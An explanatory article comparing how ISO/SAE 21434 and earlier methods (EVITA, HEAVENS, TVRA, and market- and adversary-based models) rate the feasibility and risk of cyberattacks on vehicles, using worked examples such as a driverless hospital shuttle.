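The attack vector is a network, so the path is high.

The ratings can differ without contradiction because each approach uses a different part of what the engineers know. Attack potential uses the most, so it is the most informative rating here, but it also depends most on the engineers' estimates. If the attackers needed only a month, the total would fall from 28 to 15 and the path would be rated medium. If someone then published a finished tool that a proficient attacker could run in a day, the total would be 3. The CVSS score might rise, but the attack-vector rating would not change.

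Errors in copying the scales can affect a rating as much as differences of opinion. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10 points for an attack of up to six months, instead of the 17 in Annex G, and a maximum weight of 0.75 for the attack vector, instead of the 0.85 in CVSS. With 10 points for the time, the shuttle's path would score 21, and with a weight of 0.75, its exploitability would be 1.96. Both approaches would then rate it low, but only because of the copying errors.

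### From the rating to a risk value

The feasibility rating now meets the impact rating in a risk matrix. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the standard's example:

| Attack feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

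An attacker who controls the shuttle's steering can kill people, so the impact is severe. The attack's risk value is 2 if its feasibility is rated by attack potential, 4 if by CVSS and 5 if by attack vector. If the impact were major instead, the values would be 1, 3 and 4.

These differences can decide whether the manufacturer treats a risk. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher. A company with that threshold would accept the shuttle's risk under attack potential but would have to treat it under either of the other approaches. The choice of approach can also affect whether the approval authority's testers focus on the mobile unit.

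Annex H also offers a formula in place of the matrix, R = 1 + I × F, where I and F are numbers for the impact and feasibility grades. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) adds a factor to this formula for attacks that evade detection. The formula and the matrix can give different results. For R to run from 1 to 5, the lowest grades must count as zero, so a severe attack of very low feasibility gets a 1 from the formula but a 2 from the matrix. The formula therefore loses a useful property of the matrix, which never gives the lowest risk value to an attack that could kill somebody.

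Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that a threat scenario gets a separate risk value for each damage scenario it can cause. An attacker in the shuttle's mobile unit, for example, might crash the vehicle or merely make it stop and block the road. The feasibility would be the same in both cases, but the impact would differ.

### The easiest path counts

The shuttle example has so far included only one attack path, but a threat scenario usually has several. Under the standard's example rule, the scenario's feasibility rating is the highest among its paths.

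Suppose an attacker could also send false steering commands by breaking into the depot and connecting a small device to the shuttle's internal wiring. The engineers give this path 1 point for a week's preparation, 3 for a proficient attacker, 3 for restricted knowledge, 10 for a difficult window of opportunity and 0 for standard equipment. The total is 17, which is rated medium. The path through the mobile unit is still very low by attack potential, but the threat as a whole is now medium, and its risk value rises from 2 to 4. If the depot were unlocked most evenings, the window would be easy, the total would drop to 8 and the risk value would rise to 5.

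A team that leaves out the depot therefore gets the wrong rating, however carefully it scores the mobile unit. The rule also means that a defence lowers the rating only to that of the next easiest path, so engineers have to rate the threat again once they have blocked one path.

The highest rating does not reflect how many attack paths there are. A shuttle with one path rated medium gets the same rating as a shuttle with twenty such paths, although the second offers attackers many more chances.

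Breier and Hou add a test that doesn't use points. One attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment. As long as the dominating path is open, the dominated one cannot raise the risk, so engineers can leave it until later. In their example, every vehicle of a type stores the same secret diagnostic key in its gateway computer. An attacker could extract the key by measuring the chip's power consumption, by disturbing its supply voltage, or by reading it through a debug port that the factory left open. The debug port path scores 3 and dominates the other two, which score 8 each.

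Locking the port leaves two paths, both of which still have a high feasibility and a risk value of 4. Breier and Hou solve this by redesigning the login so that the gateway no longer contains a secret useful to an attacker.

Sometimes one attack permanently dominates another. An attacker could inject electrical faults into a computer to make it restart repeatedly, but anyone who can reach its wiring can silence it more easily by flooding the network with messages. The network's protocol allows this flooding, so no change to the computer would prevent it. In such cases, engineers can set the harder attack aside for good and record why.

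### Several steps on one path

Within a single path, by contrast, the attacker has to complete every step. Annex G's points apply to the complete path, and analysts differ on how to derive them from the separate steps. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), written before ISO/SAE published the final standard, takes the most demanding level of each factor. If one step needs an expert and another a proficient attacker, the path needs an expert. Unger and colleagues add up the steps' points for each factor, up to that factor's maximum. A tool called DefenseWeaver also accumulates a score from step to step, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025).

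An invented path with two steps shows how much this matters.

| | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Step 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Path, most demanding levels | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | Low |
| Path, points added | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 25 | Very low |

Neither adding the points for each step nor taking the most demanding level is quite right. Adding points for expertise counts the same person twice, since the expert who completed step 1 is still available for step 2. Time does accumulate, but adding its points gives the wrong total. Two steps of a month each come to 8 points by addition and 4 by the most demanding level, while the table gives 17 to an attack that takes two months.

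### Planned additions

The working group behind ISO/SAE 21434 has spent four years on a companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which covers cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional standard. This one would be valid for three years and could be extended once for another three, according to Wooderson (2025) in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*.

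A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) sets how rigorously engineers must work to protect something. Annex E of the 2021 standard describes four levels, CAL1 to CAL4. Lightman (2025), in *Overview of PAS 8475*, reports that the draft cuts them to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. Lightman, who co-chairs the project, says the level affects which activities the engineers perform, how deeply and how formally they perform them, and how independent the people who check the work must be.

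Wooderson's slides compare a proposal for independent assessment at different cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) with existing practice in safety engineering, where a HARA gives each safety goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the least strict, to D. Under the proposal, CAL1 would require no assessment, like ASIL A. CAL2, like ASIL C, would require an assessor who does not report to the same direct superior as the people who did the work. CAL3, like ASIL D, would require an assessor from outside the responsible department, with separate management and resources.

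Engineers derive the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) from the impact and the attack vector, without the feasibility score. Lightman argues that a level chosen at the start of a project should depend on factors that stay constant, whereas risk changes over time. The shuttle's mobile unit, with a severe impact and a network connection, would therefore need rigorous work even though the attack's feasibility is very low under the attack potential method. In the Annex E example, attacks that need physical access get the lowest levels, and Breier and Hou criticise this for hardware that holds a key shared by a whole fleet.

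Each security goal's level passes to the requirements that engineers derive from it, and then to the components that must meet them. If a gateway has nine requirements at CAL1 and one at CAL3, its makers develop the whole gateway to CAL3. The work required for CAL3 is harder to standardise, because a company assembling a whole vehicle cannot apply the mathematical proof methods that a chip designer can use on a circuit. Wooderson suggests separate profiles for each tier of the supply chain.

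Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is the rating that an attack path should have once the defences are in place. It would let a customer tell a supplier how strong a defence must be without prescribing the defence. In Lightman's example, a manufacturer orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and asks for "TAF 1" on its communication path, meaning the supplier must reduce the feasibility to medium. The manufacturer doesn't have to reveal the design of the rest of the system.

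With attack potential, a supplier could work towards such a target point by point. An attack that takes a proficient person with specialised equipment a week scores 8. If a redesign makes it take an expert a month with the same equipment, it scores 14 and is rated medium. With the attack-vector approach, the supplier could improve the rating only by changing the type of connection, so a contract that names a TAF also needs to name the rating approach. The draft puts TAF in an informative annex, so using it will be optional.

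Publication has slipped repeatedly. Krzeszewski (2024) planned it for the end of July 2025, and by December 2025 Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a draft edition dated July 2026 in its catalogue (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026). In October 2026 Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication".

The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will draw on this work. Krzeszewski reports that the working group also plans more guidance on conducting a TARA in different situations, for example as a supplier. It intends to include at least two worked examples, so that companies don't treat a single example as a blueprint.

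## How did earlier methods score the same attacks?

*A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues, 2023) traces the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 to four earlier methods: OCTAVE, EVITA, TVRA and HEAVENS. OCTAVE dates from 1999 and helps organisations of any kind review their risks. The other three grade particular attacks on vehicles or their radio links, so engineers can score one attack by several methods and compare the results. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) reported that several companies were still actively using HEAVENS.

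### From effort to probability in EVITA

EVITA, the European project behind the "dark-side scenarios", published its method in 2009. The method scores the same five factors as Annex G, with the same points, but adds two refinements. An attack that takes up to three months gets 10 points, between the 4 for up to one month and the 17 for up to six months. An attack that takes too long to be useful, or needs more access than anyone could get, scores infinity. Abouelnaga and Jakobs probably merged two rows of EVITA's time scale when they gave 10 points for up to six months.

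The engineers add up the points and convert the total into an attack probability class, P.

| Total points | EVITA class P | Grade in ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 5 | High |
| 10–13 | 4 | High |
| 14–19 | 3 | Medium |
| 20–24 | 2 | Low |
| 25 or more | 1 | Very low |

Ruddle and colleagues justify the conversion on the grounds that many people could manage an easy attack and few a hard one. They don't estimate whether any of those people would try. "To be on the safe side", they assume that somebody will carry out every possible attack that promises even a small benefit. In terms of the earlier formula *a* × *p*, they therefore grade only *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They rank *p* in classes without giving percentages.

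### A false brake warning, worked through

EVITA's engineers assign a likelihood class to each attack step and combine the classes in an attack tree. If any one of several steps is enough (OR), the goal gets the highest class among them. If the attacker must complete every step (AND), the goal gets the lowest class, which is that of the hardest step.

In one of their trees, a car brakes by itself when a vehicle ahead broadcasts an emergency warning, and the attacker wants it to brake for no reason. One route is to send a false warning by radio and also feed the car a false satellite position, so that the emergency seems to be just ahead. Ruddle and colleagues give the radio message 1 point for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment, for a total of 8, which is class 5. The false position takes longer to prepare and gets 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points, which is class 4. The attacker needs both, so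 this route is class 4. The main routes compare as follows.

| Way to make the car brake | Classes of the steps | Class of the route |
|---|---|---|
| False radio warning and false satellite position | 5 AND 4 | 4 |
| Malware loaded into a control computer during a software update | 3 | 3 |
| Flaw in the computer that manages the brakes | 2 | 2 |
| Takeover of the dashboard computer and access to in-car connections | 1 AND 3 | 1 |
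| Malicious software in the sensors that watch the road | 1 | 1 |
| Any of these | OR | 4 |

The dashboard takeover scores 21 points elsewhere in the same document, which should make it class 2. This error does not affect the result here, because only the easiest route counts.

Applied to real probabilities, these rules would give only rough bounds. The chance of completing all the steps cannot be higher than the chance of completing the hardest one, and it is usually lower. For example, two independent steps that each work half the time both work only a quarter of the time. With alternative routes, the rule would tend to underestimate the attacker's chance, since two independent routes that each work half the time give a three-in-four chance of success. An extra step can also leave the score unchanged. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*, a shorter account of the same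 project by Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues, describes a car that compares a warning with its own radar, laser or camera data before braking. Deceiving such sensors from outside is class 5 in EVITA's list, so adding this step to the route would leave it at class 4.

A step's score also depends on how the step is described. Ruddle and colleagues give 8 points to sending "corrupt or fake" radio messages but 23 to intercepting, altering or replaying them, because a receiver accepts an injected message only if the attacker uses the protocol correctly. A car likewise brakes only if it accepts the false brake warning, so the 23-point description seems to fit at least as well. With 23 points, the radio step would drop to class 2, and the malware route, at class 3, would become the easiest. Henniger and colleagues describe the step as forwarding a genuine warning from somewhere else and keep the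 8 points.

### Severity and controllability

EVITA rates the severity of harm, S, from 0 to 4, separately for safety, privacy, money and operation. It extends the injury scale in a draft of ISO 26262 to count vehicles, so life-threatening injuries score 3 in one vehicle and 4 in several. For safety it also rates controllability, C, which is how well the people involved can avert harm once something has gone wrong. At C1 a normal human response usually prevents the accident, and at C4 no human response can influence the outcome.

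A "risk graph", which is a lookup table, turns the three numbers into a risk level from R0 to R7+. A single formula reproduces all of its entries for severities of 1 or more:

R = S + P + C − 4

Negative results become 0, and anything above 7 becomes 7+, the level that Ruddle and colleagues think nobody is likely to accept. For harm other than injury, controllability (C) is always 1. They rate the false braking at severity 4 and controllability 3, which gives 4 + 4 + 3 − 4 = 7. If the manufacturer blocked the radio route, the risk would still be 6 because of the malware route.

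Henniger and colleagues score the same attack at R4. They also put it in class 4, but they rate both severity and controllability 2. They may have had a gentler system in mind, because the one they describe brakes a little ahead of the driver and must always stay controllable. The attacker is the same in both accounts, so the three-level difference in risk comes entirely from the severity and controllability ratings.

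The formula adds classes, so a one-class change in attack effort counts as much as a one-class change in injury. That would make sense if each step on every scale multiplied likelihood or harm by the same factor, such as ten, because adding classes would then amount to multiplying likelihood by harm. EVITA's classes are not defined this way, so an R6 is worse than an R5 by an unknown amount.

### HEAVENS and the missing factor

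HEAVENS (Healing Vulnerabilities to Enhance Software Security and Safety) was a Swedish project. According to its final report, from the innovation agency Vinnova, the staff reviewed methods from IT security, telecommunications, software engineering and defence before adapting them to vehicles.

In the 2016 version, engineers pair each asset with the threats on the STRIDE checklist. They score each pair from 0 to 3 on expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The sum of these scores, which can be weighted, determines which of five threat levels the pair receives. The threat level and impact level together give a "security level". The designers left out elapsed time, arguing that the other four parameters already imply it.

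Lautenbach and colleagues list 12 changes that HEAVENS needed to comply with ISO/SAE 21434 and 5 more that respond to problems in industrial use. In HEAVENS 2.0, engineers rate whole attack paths instead of threat-asset pairs, which is more realistic but takes longer. They also write damage scenarios and now put the road user first instead of the manufacturer. The standard's grades and risk values replace the old threat, impact and security levels, and the assessment now ends with a decision on how to treat the risk.

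Users had found it confusing that a low sum meant a high threat, so the revision turns the marks round.

| Mark | Expertise | Knowledge | Window of opportunity | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Multiple experts | Critical | Small | Multiple bespoke |
| 1 | Expert | Sensitive | Medium | Bespoke |
| 2 | Proficient | Restricted | Large | Specialised |
| 3 | Layman | Public | Unlimited | Standard |

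With equal weights, engineers divide the sum by 12, the highest possible total. A result below 0.30 means very low feasibility, below 0.60 low, below 0.80 medium, and 0.80 or above high. To shorten arguments about the window of opportunity, they look up its score using the answers to two simpler questions. They ask how close the attacker must get, from dismantling a component to working from anywhere, and how often the target is exposed.

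The hospital shuttle is a good test of scoring without elapsed time. Taking over the mobile unit needs several experts (0), restricted knowledge (2), an unlimited window (3) and ordinary computers (3). The total is 8 out of 12, or 0.67, which is medium feasibility. Breaking into the depot to wire in a small device needs a proficient person (2), restricted knowledge (2), a small window (0) and standard equipment (3). The total is 7 out of 12, or 0.58, which is low.

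Attack potential under Annex G ranked these two attacks in the opposite order, rating the mobile unit very low at 28 points and the depot medium at 17. Half a year of work accounted for 17 of the mobile unit's 28 points. The other parameters don't imply the elapsed time when the attackers are patient specialists with ordinary laptops. Lautenbach and colleagues allow teams to add elapsed time back as a fifth parameter. If half a year got a mark of 0, the mobile unit would score 8 out of 15, or 0.53, and drop to low. One advantage of leaving time out is that the rating doesn't depend on a guess about how long research will take.

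HEAVENS 2.0 offers a shortcut for a first pass. Engineers rate the feasibility of remote attacks as high and of physical attacks as low, then return to the riskiest cases later for a full rating. Abouelnaga and Jakobs used this shortcut for HEAVENS 2.0 when they applied both it and EVITA to false speed limits. Under EVITA, an attack that impersonates the road authority by radio reached class 2, with risk levels of R2 for safety, R1 for money and R3 for operation. Under HEAVENS 2.0, the same attack had high feasibility and the maximum risk value of 5. Much of the difference comes from the shortcut, because EVITA's engineers had scored the radio attack in full.

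### An average that can hide a death

HEAVENS 2.0 also combines the categories of harm into one impact score. Engineers mark each category 0, 1, 10 or 100, weight the marks, add them and divide by the highest possible total. Lautenbach and colleagues work through an attack that makes a lorry's speed limiter slow the lorry without cause. They give a weight of 10 each to safety and the fleet owner's losses, and 1 each to the driver's finances, operation and privacy.

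The lorry may become unusable (100 for operation), the risk of injury is slight (1) and the fleet owner loses a significant sum (10). The score is (10 × 1 + 100 + 10 × 10) / 2,300 = 0.091. The impact is major, as it is for any score from 0.05 up to 0.45.

With the same weights, an attack that killed somebody and caused no other loss would score 10 × 100 / 2,300 = 0.43, which is also major, just short of severe. In practice a fatal crash would usually disable the vehicle too, which would raise the score to 0.48 and make it severe. But the rating of a death shouldn't depend on damage to the lorry. Lautenbach and colleagues introduced the division so that a company could add categories without redrawing the thresholds, and each added category reduces the effect of the others on the score.

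Their risk matrix is stricter than the example in ISO/SAE 21434. A severe impact with very low feasibility has a risk value of 3 instead of 2. They regard values of 1 and 2 as acceptable in most cases, so a team that follows them would normally have to treat every attack with a severe impact, however hard the attack is to carry out.

### Likelihood in TVRA

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed threat, vulnerability and risk analysis (TVRA). Its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2017) applies the method to the short-range radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside units. Analysts score the familiar five factors with slightly different points (for example, expert skill adds 5 and a difficult window of opportunity adds 12). They convert the total into a likelihood of 1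 (unlikely), 2 (possible) or 3 (likely), then multiply it by an impact score from 1 to 3.

An attacker might flood a vehicle with radio messages so that it misses a collision warning. ETSI gives this attack 1 point for time, 5 for expertise, 1 for knowledge, 1 for window of opportunity and 3 for equipment. The total of 11 is a moderate attack potential, which gives a likelihood of 2. Multiplying this by the impact of 3 gives a risk of 6, which is critical.

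This likelihood depends only on the attacker's effort, not on how many attackers there are or how often they try. The study's "threat agents" are mostly equipment and software, such as a jammer or malware in a roadside unit, so the analysts had no attackers whose motives they could assess.

TVRA multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 3, so the only possible results are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The general method classes a 3 as a minor risk, but for the transport study ETSI raised it to major because "a more even spread of values gives better results". An even spread makes a list easier to sort, but it is not evidence that the risks are larger. The change matters because ETSI accepts only minor risks and requires countermeasures for the rest. A takeover of the shuttle's steering that needed half a year and several experts would presumably be unlikely (1) with a high impact (3),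 so it would be acceptable on the general scale but not on the transport one.

The printed ratings also contain mistakes. For theft of personal information from a vehicle, the points add up to 7, but the table gives 12. The study rates a total of 7 as basic when the target is a roadside unit. The same rating here would raise the likelihood from 2 to 3 and the risk from 6 to 9. Both risk values are critical, so the error changes no decision.

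Unlike EVITA and HEAVENS, TVRA weighs the drawbacks of each countermeasure against its benefits. For example, having vehicles broadcast their routine messages less than ten times a second would make the radio channel less crowded but might delay an urgent warning. ETSI also distinguishes redesigning a system, which can reduce both likelihood and impact, from adding protection to it, which can reduce only likelihood.

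Oham, Jurdak and Jha (2019), in *Risk Analysis Study of Fully Autonomous Vehicle*, applied part of TVRA to a driverless vehicle. Their main addition is the passenger, who may bring a compromised device on board or fall for a fraudulent message on a phone connected to the vehicle. They rated both routes critical.

They rated 11 of 17 threats critical, 5 major and 1 low, which gives a manufacturer little help in deciding where to start. Every high-impact threat came out critical, so their likelihood scores never lowered such a threat's rating. They also assumed that nobody attacks the internet side directly, which leaves out much of what a criminal group might try against a fleet's control servers. Benyahya and colleagues find that TVRA itself suits radio links but misses the components inside the vehicle.

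### What the standard kept

The table compares what each method counts when engineers rate an attack. For ISO/SAE 21434 it shows the attack potential approach.

| | EVITA (2009) | HEAVENS (2016) | HEAVENS 2.0 (2021) | TVRA (2017 study) | ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Yes | No | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
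| Access | Yes | Yes | Yes, from two questions | Yes | Yes |
| Equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motive | No; assumes that somebody will try | No | No | No | No |
| Controllability | Yes, for safety | No | No | No | No |
| Result for the attack | Probability class, 1 to 5 | Threat level, five steps | Feasibility, four grades | Likelihood, 1 to 3 | Feasibility, four grades |

Almost all of EVITA's scoring carried over into the standard, partly because both documents drew on ISO/IEC 18045. The standard kept EVITA's four kinds of harm. It also kept the OR rule, in its example of giving a threat the rating of its easiest path. The AND rule did not become common practice. For the invented two-step path in the previous section, whose steps have 15 and 11 points, the AND rule would give class 3, equivalent to medium. Taking the most demanding levels gave low, and adding the points gave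 very low.

The standard dropped the words "probability" and "likelihood" from the rating, which is an improvement, since none of these methods had measured either. Its TARA also leaves out TVRA's comparison of costs and benefits. It drops EVITA's extra severity class for harm in several vehicles because the standard takes its safety ratings from ISO 26262. A fleet-wide attack that kills people in a hundred shuttles therefore gets the same safety rating as an attack that kills one passenger.

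Most later methods also dropped controllability. Benyahya and colleagues found only a few that use it, including RACE, SARA, VeRA and TARA+. In EVITA, controllability could outweigh considerable attacker effort. The false braking would be rated R5 if a driver could easily correct it and R7+ if nobody could.

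## Do the estimates count whether anyone wants to attack?

The five factors of attack potential measure what an attack requires of the attacker, not what the attacker would gain. Two attacks with the same total get the same rating even if one would earn a gang a million euros and the other would earn nothing.

The points table for attack potential has no row for motivation, although some authors write that the method captures attackers' intentions. The Common Criteria, the certification scheme the method came from, encourage this reading by defining attack potential in terms of an attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. In that scheme, motivation matters earlier, when somebody decides how strong an attacker a product should withstand. A bank card, for example, has to resist more determined people than a library card. A TARA has no such step. Libraries of threat agents do record motive,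 but Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives engineers nowhere to enter it.

### Reasons to leave motive out

Nobody can observe a motive in advance. Engineers can buy the hospital shuttle's mobile unit, try to break into it and time themselves, but they can't test what a criminal group wants. Two teams that disagree about a motive have no way to settle it, and a manufacturer short of money could always argue that nobody would bother to attack.

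Attackers' motives also change faster than vehicles do. A shuttle designed today may still be on the road in the 2040s, after its operator has been sold, a war has begun or thieves have found a market for its sensors. The maker can sometimes counter a new attack with a software update, but it can't add a missing security chip to ten thousand vehicles at reasonable cost.

The EVITA engineers were persuaded by the argument that people will attempt attacks that are easy. If an attack takes almost no effort or money, almost any motive is enough, including boredom. Ease is therefore a fair guide to how often people will attempt the easiest attacks, particularly once somebody has published a tool.

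The effort an attack takes can be a poor guide to its likelihood. Cutting the brake lines of a parked car takes a few minutes and a cheap tool, but it rarely happens because few people want to do it and the police would investigate. Only people who expect a large reward will spend half a year on an attack, so whether anyone attempts one depends on the size of the reward.

### The cost of leaving it out

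Suppose the shuttle's maker faces two attacks with severe impact and has money for one defence. In the first attack, somebody sends false positioning signals to push the shuttle off the road. The engineers rate its feasibility high, so its risk value is 5. In the second, operators switch off the safety monitor because it keeps stopping the shuttle for plastic bags. This attack is a little harder, so the engineers rate its feasibility medium and its risk value is 4. The maker therefore defends against the first attack, even though almost nobody would profit from it, and does nothing about the second, which any operator with a timetable might pay for.

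The impact rating gives some indirect information about motive. When a thief takes cargo, the owner's loss is roughly the thief's gain, so a high financial impact also suggests a strong motive. But most attackers, apart from terrorists, hostile states and a few fraudsters, gain nothing from a crash that injures passengers. A TARA is therefore least informative about motive for physical injury, the most severe category of impact.

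### Looking for customers

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), from the Politecnico di Torino and the engine software company PUNCH Softronix, tries to measure demand for attacks directly. It starts from attacks that a vehicle's owner wants, such as reprogramming the engine computer for more power or disabling the diesel particulate filter, which traps soot, to save on maintenance.

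One objection to ISO/SAE 21434 is that its fixed weights, borrowed from office IT, do not suit an engine. The attack-vector approach gives physical attacks the lowest feasibility rating. But an owner has unlimited time alone with the vehicle, and anyone in the cabin can reach the engine computer's internal network through the diagnostic port. Remote attacks on the engine computer are uncommon and hard if it can't receive updates over the air. The same objection applies to the low assurance levels for physical attacks.

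The criticism is right about the attack-vector approach and CVSS. Oberti and colleagues say that all three of the standard's example approaches mislead, but the attack-potential approach does much better than they suggest. An owner who buys a finished tuning device needs less than a day, no expertise and no secret knowledge, and has unlimited access to the vehicle. Even with 4 points for specialised equipment, the total is 4 and the feasibility is rated high. The weights can also be changed, since they are only examples.

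Their own procedure begins with a type of vehicle, a region and a category of use. An analyst supplies a starting list of hashtags, including #dpfdelete, #egroff and #chiptuning, and software searches Twitter for posts containing them. The software uses the number of posts, views and interactions to calculate a "social attraction index" for each attack and estimate the attack's probability. It also collects new hashtags for the next search.

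The analysts then separate attacks that the owner approves from those that an outsider commits against the owner. Outsiders' attacks keep the standard's ratings, because most social media posts about attacks concern owner-approved ones. For owner-approved attacks, the software corrects the rating of each attack vector according to the index and produces a new table in the standard's format.

In the paper's example, the standard's table rates reprogramming the engine computer by physical access as very low feasibility, although a yearly industry report from the security company Upstream lists such attacks as frequent. Counting all available posts moved the physical route up the table. Counting only recent posts (the paper gives both 2021 and 2022 as the starting year) put the local route through the diagnostic port above it. The rating depends on how far back the analyst looks, which is awkward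 for a procedure meant to correct a static one but also supports the argument that demand shifts within a few years.

### What a tampering device is worth

The same framework includes a financial estimate, which treats tampering as a business. It starts with the yearly market value, *MV*:

MV = PAE × PPIA

*PAE* is the number of potential attackers, which the software calculates by multiplying vehicle sales by the percentage of owners likely to tamper. *PPIA* is the highest price an owner would pay, taken from online offers. For excavators in Europe, the software found that disabling the particulate filter was the most popular attack. It found 1,406 potential attackers for one large manufacturer and an average device price of €360, so the market is worth 1,406 × €360 = €506,160 a year.

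The people who develop the device have to recover what they invest in it. Their fixed cost, *FC*, covers working hours and laboratory equipment. If *VCU* is the cost of making and fitting one device, and *n* competing developers share the market equally, each of them breaks even when

FC = PAE × (PPIA − VCU) / n

With a margin of €310 per device and three competitors, this gives 1,406 × 310 / 3, or about €145,286. Oberti and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer should protect the filter against an investment of up to that amount.

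The €145,286 figure is a far more useful target than "medium" because engineers can compare it with the cost of laboratory time. However, it depends heavily on its assumptions. A developer without competitors could recover €435,860, three times as much. The calculation also counts only one year of sales, but a seller may offer the same device for five years and so could afford to spend more. A manufacturer that took €145,286 as the upper limit would probably build too weak a defence.

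There is also little evidence that the method works. The main check on the popularity ratings is their agreement with Upstream's report, and the same company's annual report supplied the number of potential attackers for the excavator. Oberti and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that attackers could poison the data with false posts. They plan to filter out fake messages and to search the deep web for signs of outsiders' attacks.

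For driverless vehicles, the bigger difficulty is that the customers are few and discreet. Thousands of excavator and lorry owners discuss their filters in public, but perhaps forty companies run driverless shuttles in a region, and none of them will post that it wants to silence a safety monitor. The financial formula still works if someone can guess the price. If forty operators each paid €5,000 for a device that costs €500 to make, a single developer could recover an investment of €180,000, more than each of the three developers in the excavator market could recover.

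### An attacker who chooses

Most serious attacks have no associated social media posts or market prices. Adversarial risk analysis instead models how the attacker decides. The statisticians David Ríos Insua and David Banks helped to develop this method, and William Caballero has worked with them on decision problems in automated driving.

The defender asks which option would be best for the attacker, given the attacker's costs, chances of success and rewards. The defender uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about the attacker's preferences, whereas classical game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's preferences. The defender then calculates how often the attack would be the attacker's best choice, which gives an estimate of the probability of an attempt.

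An invented example shows the steps. A gang is deciding whether to lock the control servers of a shuttle fleet this year and demand a ransom. The defender estimates that the attack would cost the gang €60,000 and succeed three times in ten, and that the gang could make €40,000 by spending its time on another victim. If *G* is the ransom, the gang prefers the shuttles when

0.3 × G − 60,000 > 40,000

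which means when *G* is more than about €333,000. The defender doesn't know what ransom the gang expects and treats every amount from €100,000 to €500,000 as equally probable. About 42 percent of that range lies above €333,000, so the probability of an attempt is 0.42. The probability of a successful attack is 0.42 × 0.3, or about 0.125.

The operator considers a defence that would lower the gang's chance of success from 30 to 25 percent. The gang would then need a ransom of more than €400,000.

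| | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Probability of an attempt | Probability of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.125 |
| With the defence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

A defence that makes the attack a sixth less likely to work halves the risk, because it also sometimes leads the gang to choose another target. If a successful attack would cost the operator €2 million, the expected loss falls from €250,000 to €125,000, so the defence is worth buying for less than €125,000. A feasibility rating would probably not change. The operator's calculation leaves out the harm to whoever the gang attacks instead.

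The numbers are guesses, and the effect of an error depends on which number is wrong. If the ransom could be as high as €900,000, the probability of an attempt without the defence rises from 0.42 to 0.71, but the value of the defence falls only from €125,000 to €112,500. In this example, the method supports buying the defence better than it supports any estimate of how probable the attack is.

Some attackers don't fit the model easily. A vandal may not compare options at all. A terrorist does, but isn't after money, so the defender needs a different scale of rewards and has less evidence for it. Attackers may also guess how the defender will react, and the defender may guess what they guess, and so on. Analysts have to limit how many rounds of this they model. A manufacturer would need a model for each kind of attacker and each attack, which is a lot of work for the hundreds of threats in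 a TARA. Modeling makes more sense for the few expensive decisions, such as whether to give every shuttle its own secret key.

### When the attacker is a state

Manufacturers are badly placed to judge the motives of governments, and governments have begun to do it for them. The European Union's judgement is in *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), an assessment by the NIS (network and information systems) Cooperation Group dated 30 January 2026. The group consists of representatives of the member states, the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission released the assessment on 13 February with guidance on supply chain security, according to its *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026).

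The assessment covers cars, vans, lorries and buses that are connected, automated or both, so it includes many vehicles with a human driver. Member states first asked a wide range of national experts which risks mattered most. The same experts then put each risk in an impact category and a likelihood category and gave their reasons. Finally, the group's delegates analysed the results in a workshop and long follow-up discussions, from which they drew the conclusions and recommendations.

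The experts identified 107 risks, and 14 of them had "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood. The NIS Cooperation Group made that combination the threshold for a detailed discussion because it was the highest that occurred, with no critical-impact risk rated above medium likelihood. The group also reasons that a risk at this level may need coordinated action and is too likely to dismiss.

| Part of the system | Top risks | What the attacker does |
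|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 3 | Deceives it, reaches it through another system, or corrupts its training |
| Vehicle controls | 3 | Disrupts the vehicle by radio while it is moving, overheats the battery, or manipulates the control computers |
| Communications | 1 | Uses them to get into other systems |
| Sensors | 2 | Moves from the sensors to other systems, or the other way |
| Charging | 1 | Overcharges the battery, which may explode |
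| Company servers | 2 | Hides a back door in widely used open-source software, or tampers with an update |
| High-risk suppliers | 2 | Pressures a vehicle maker or a major supplier to build in hidden means of manipulating the fleet |

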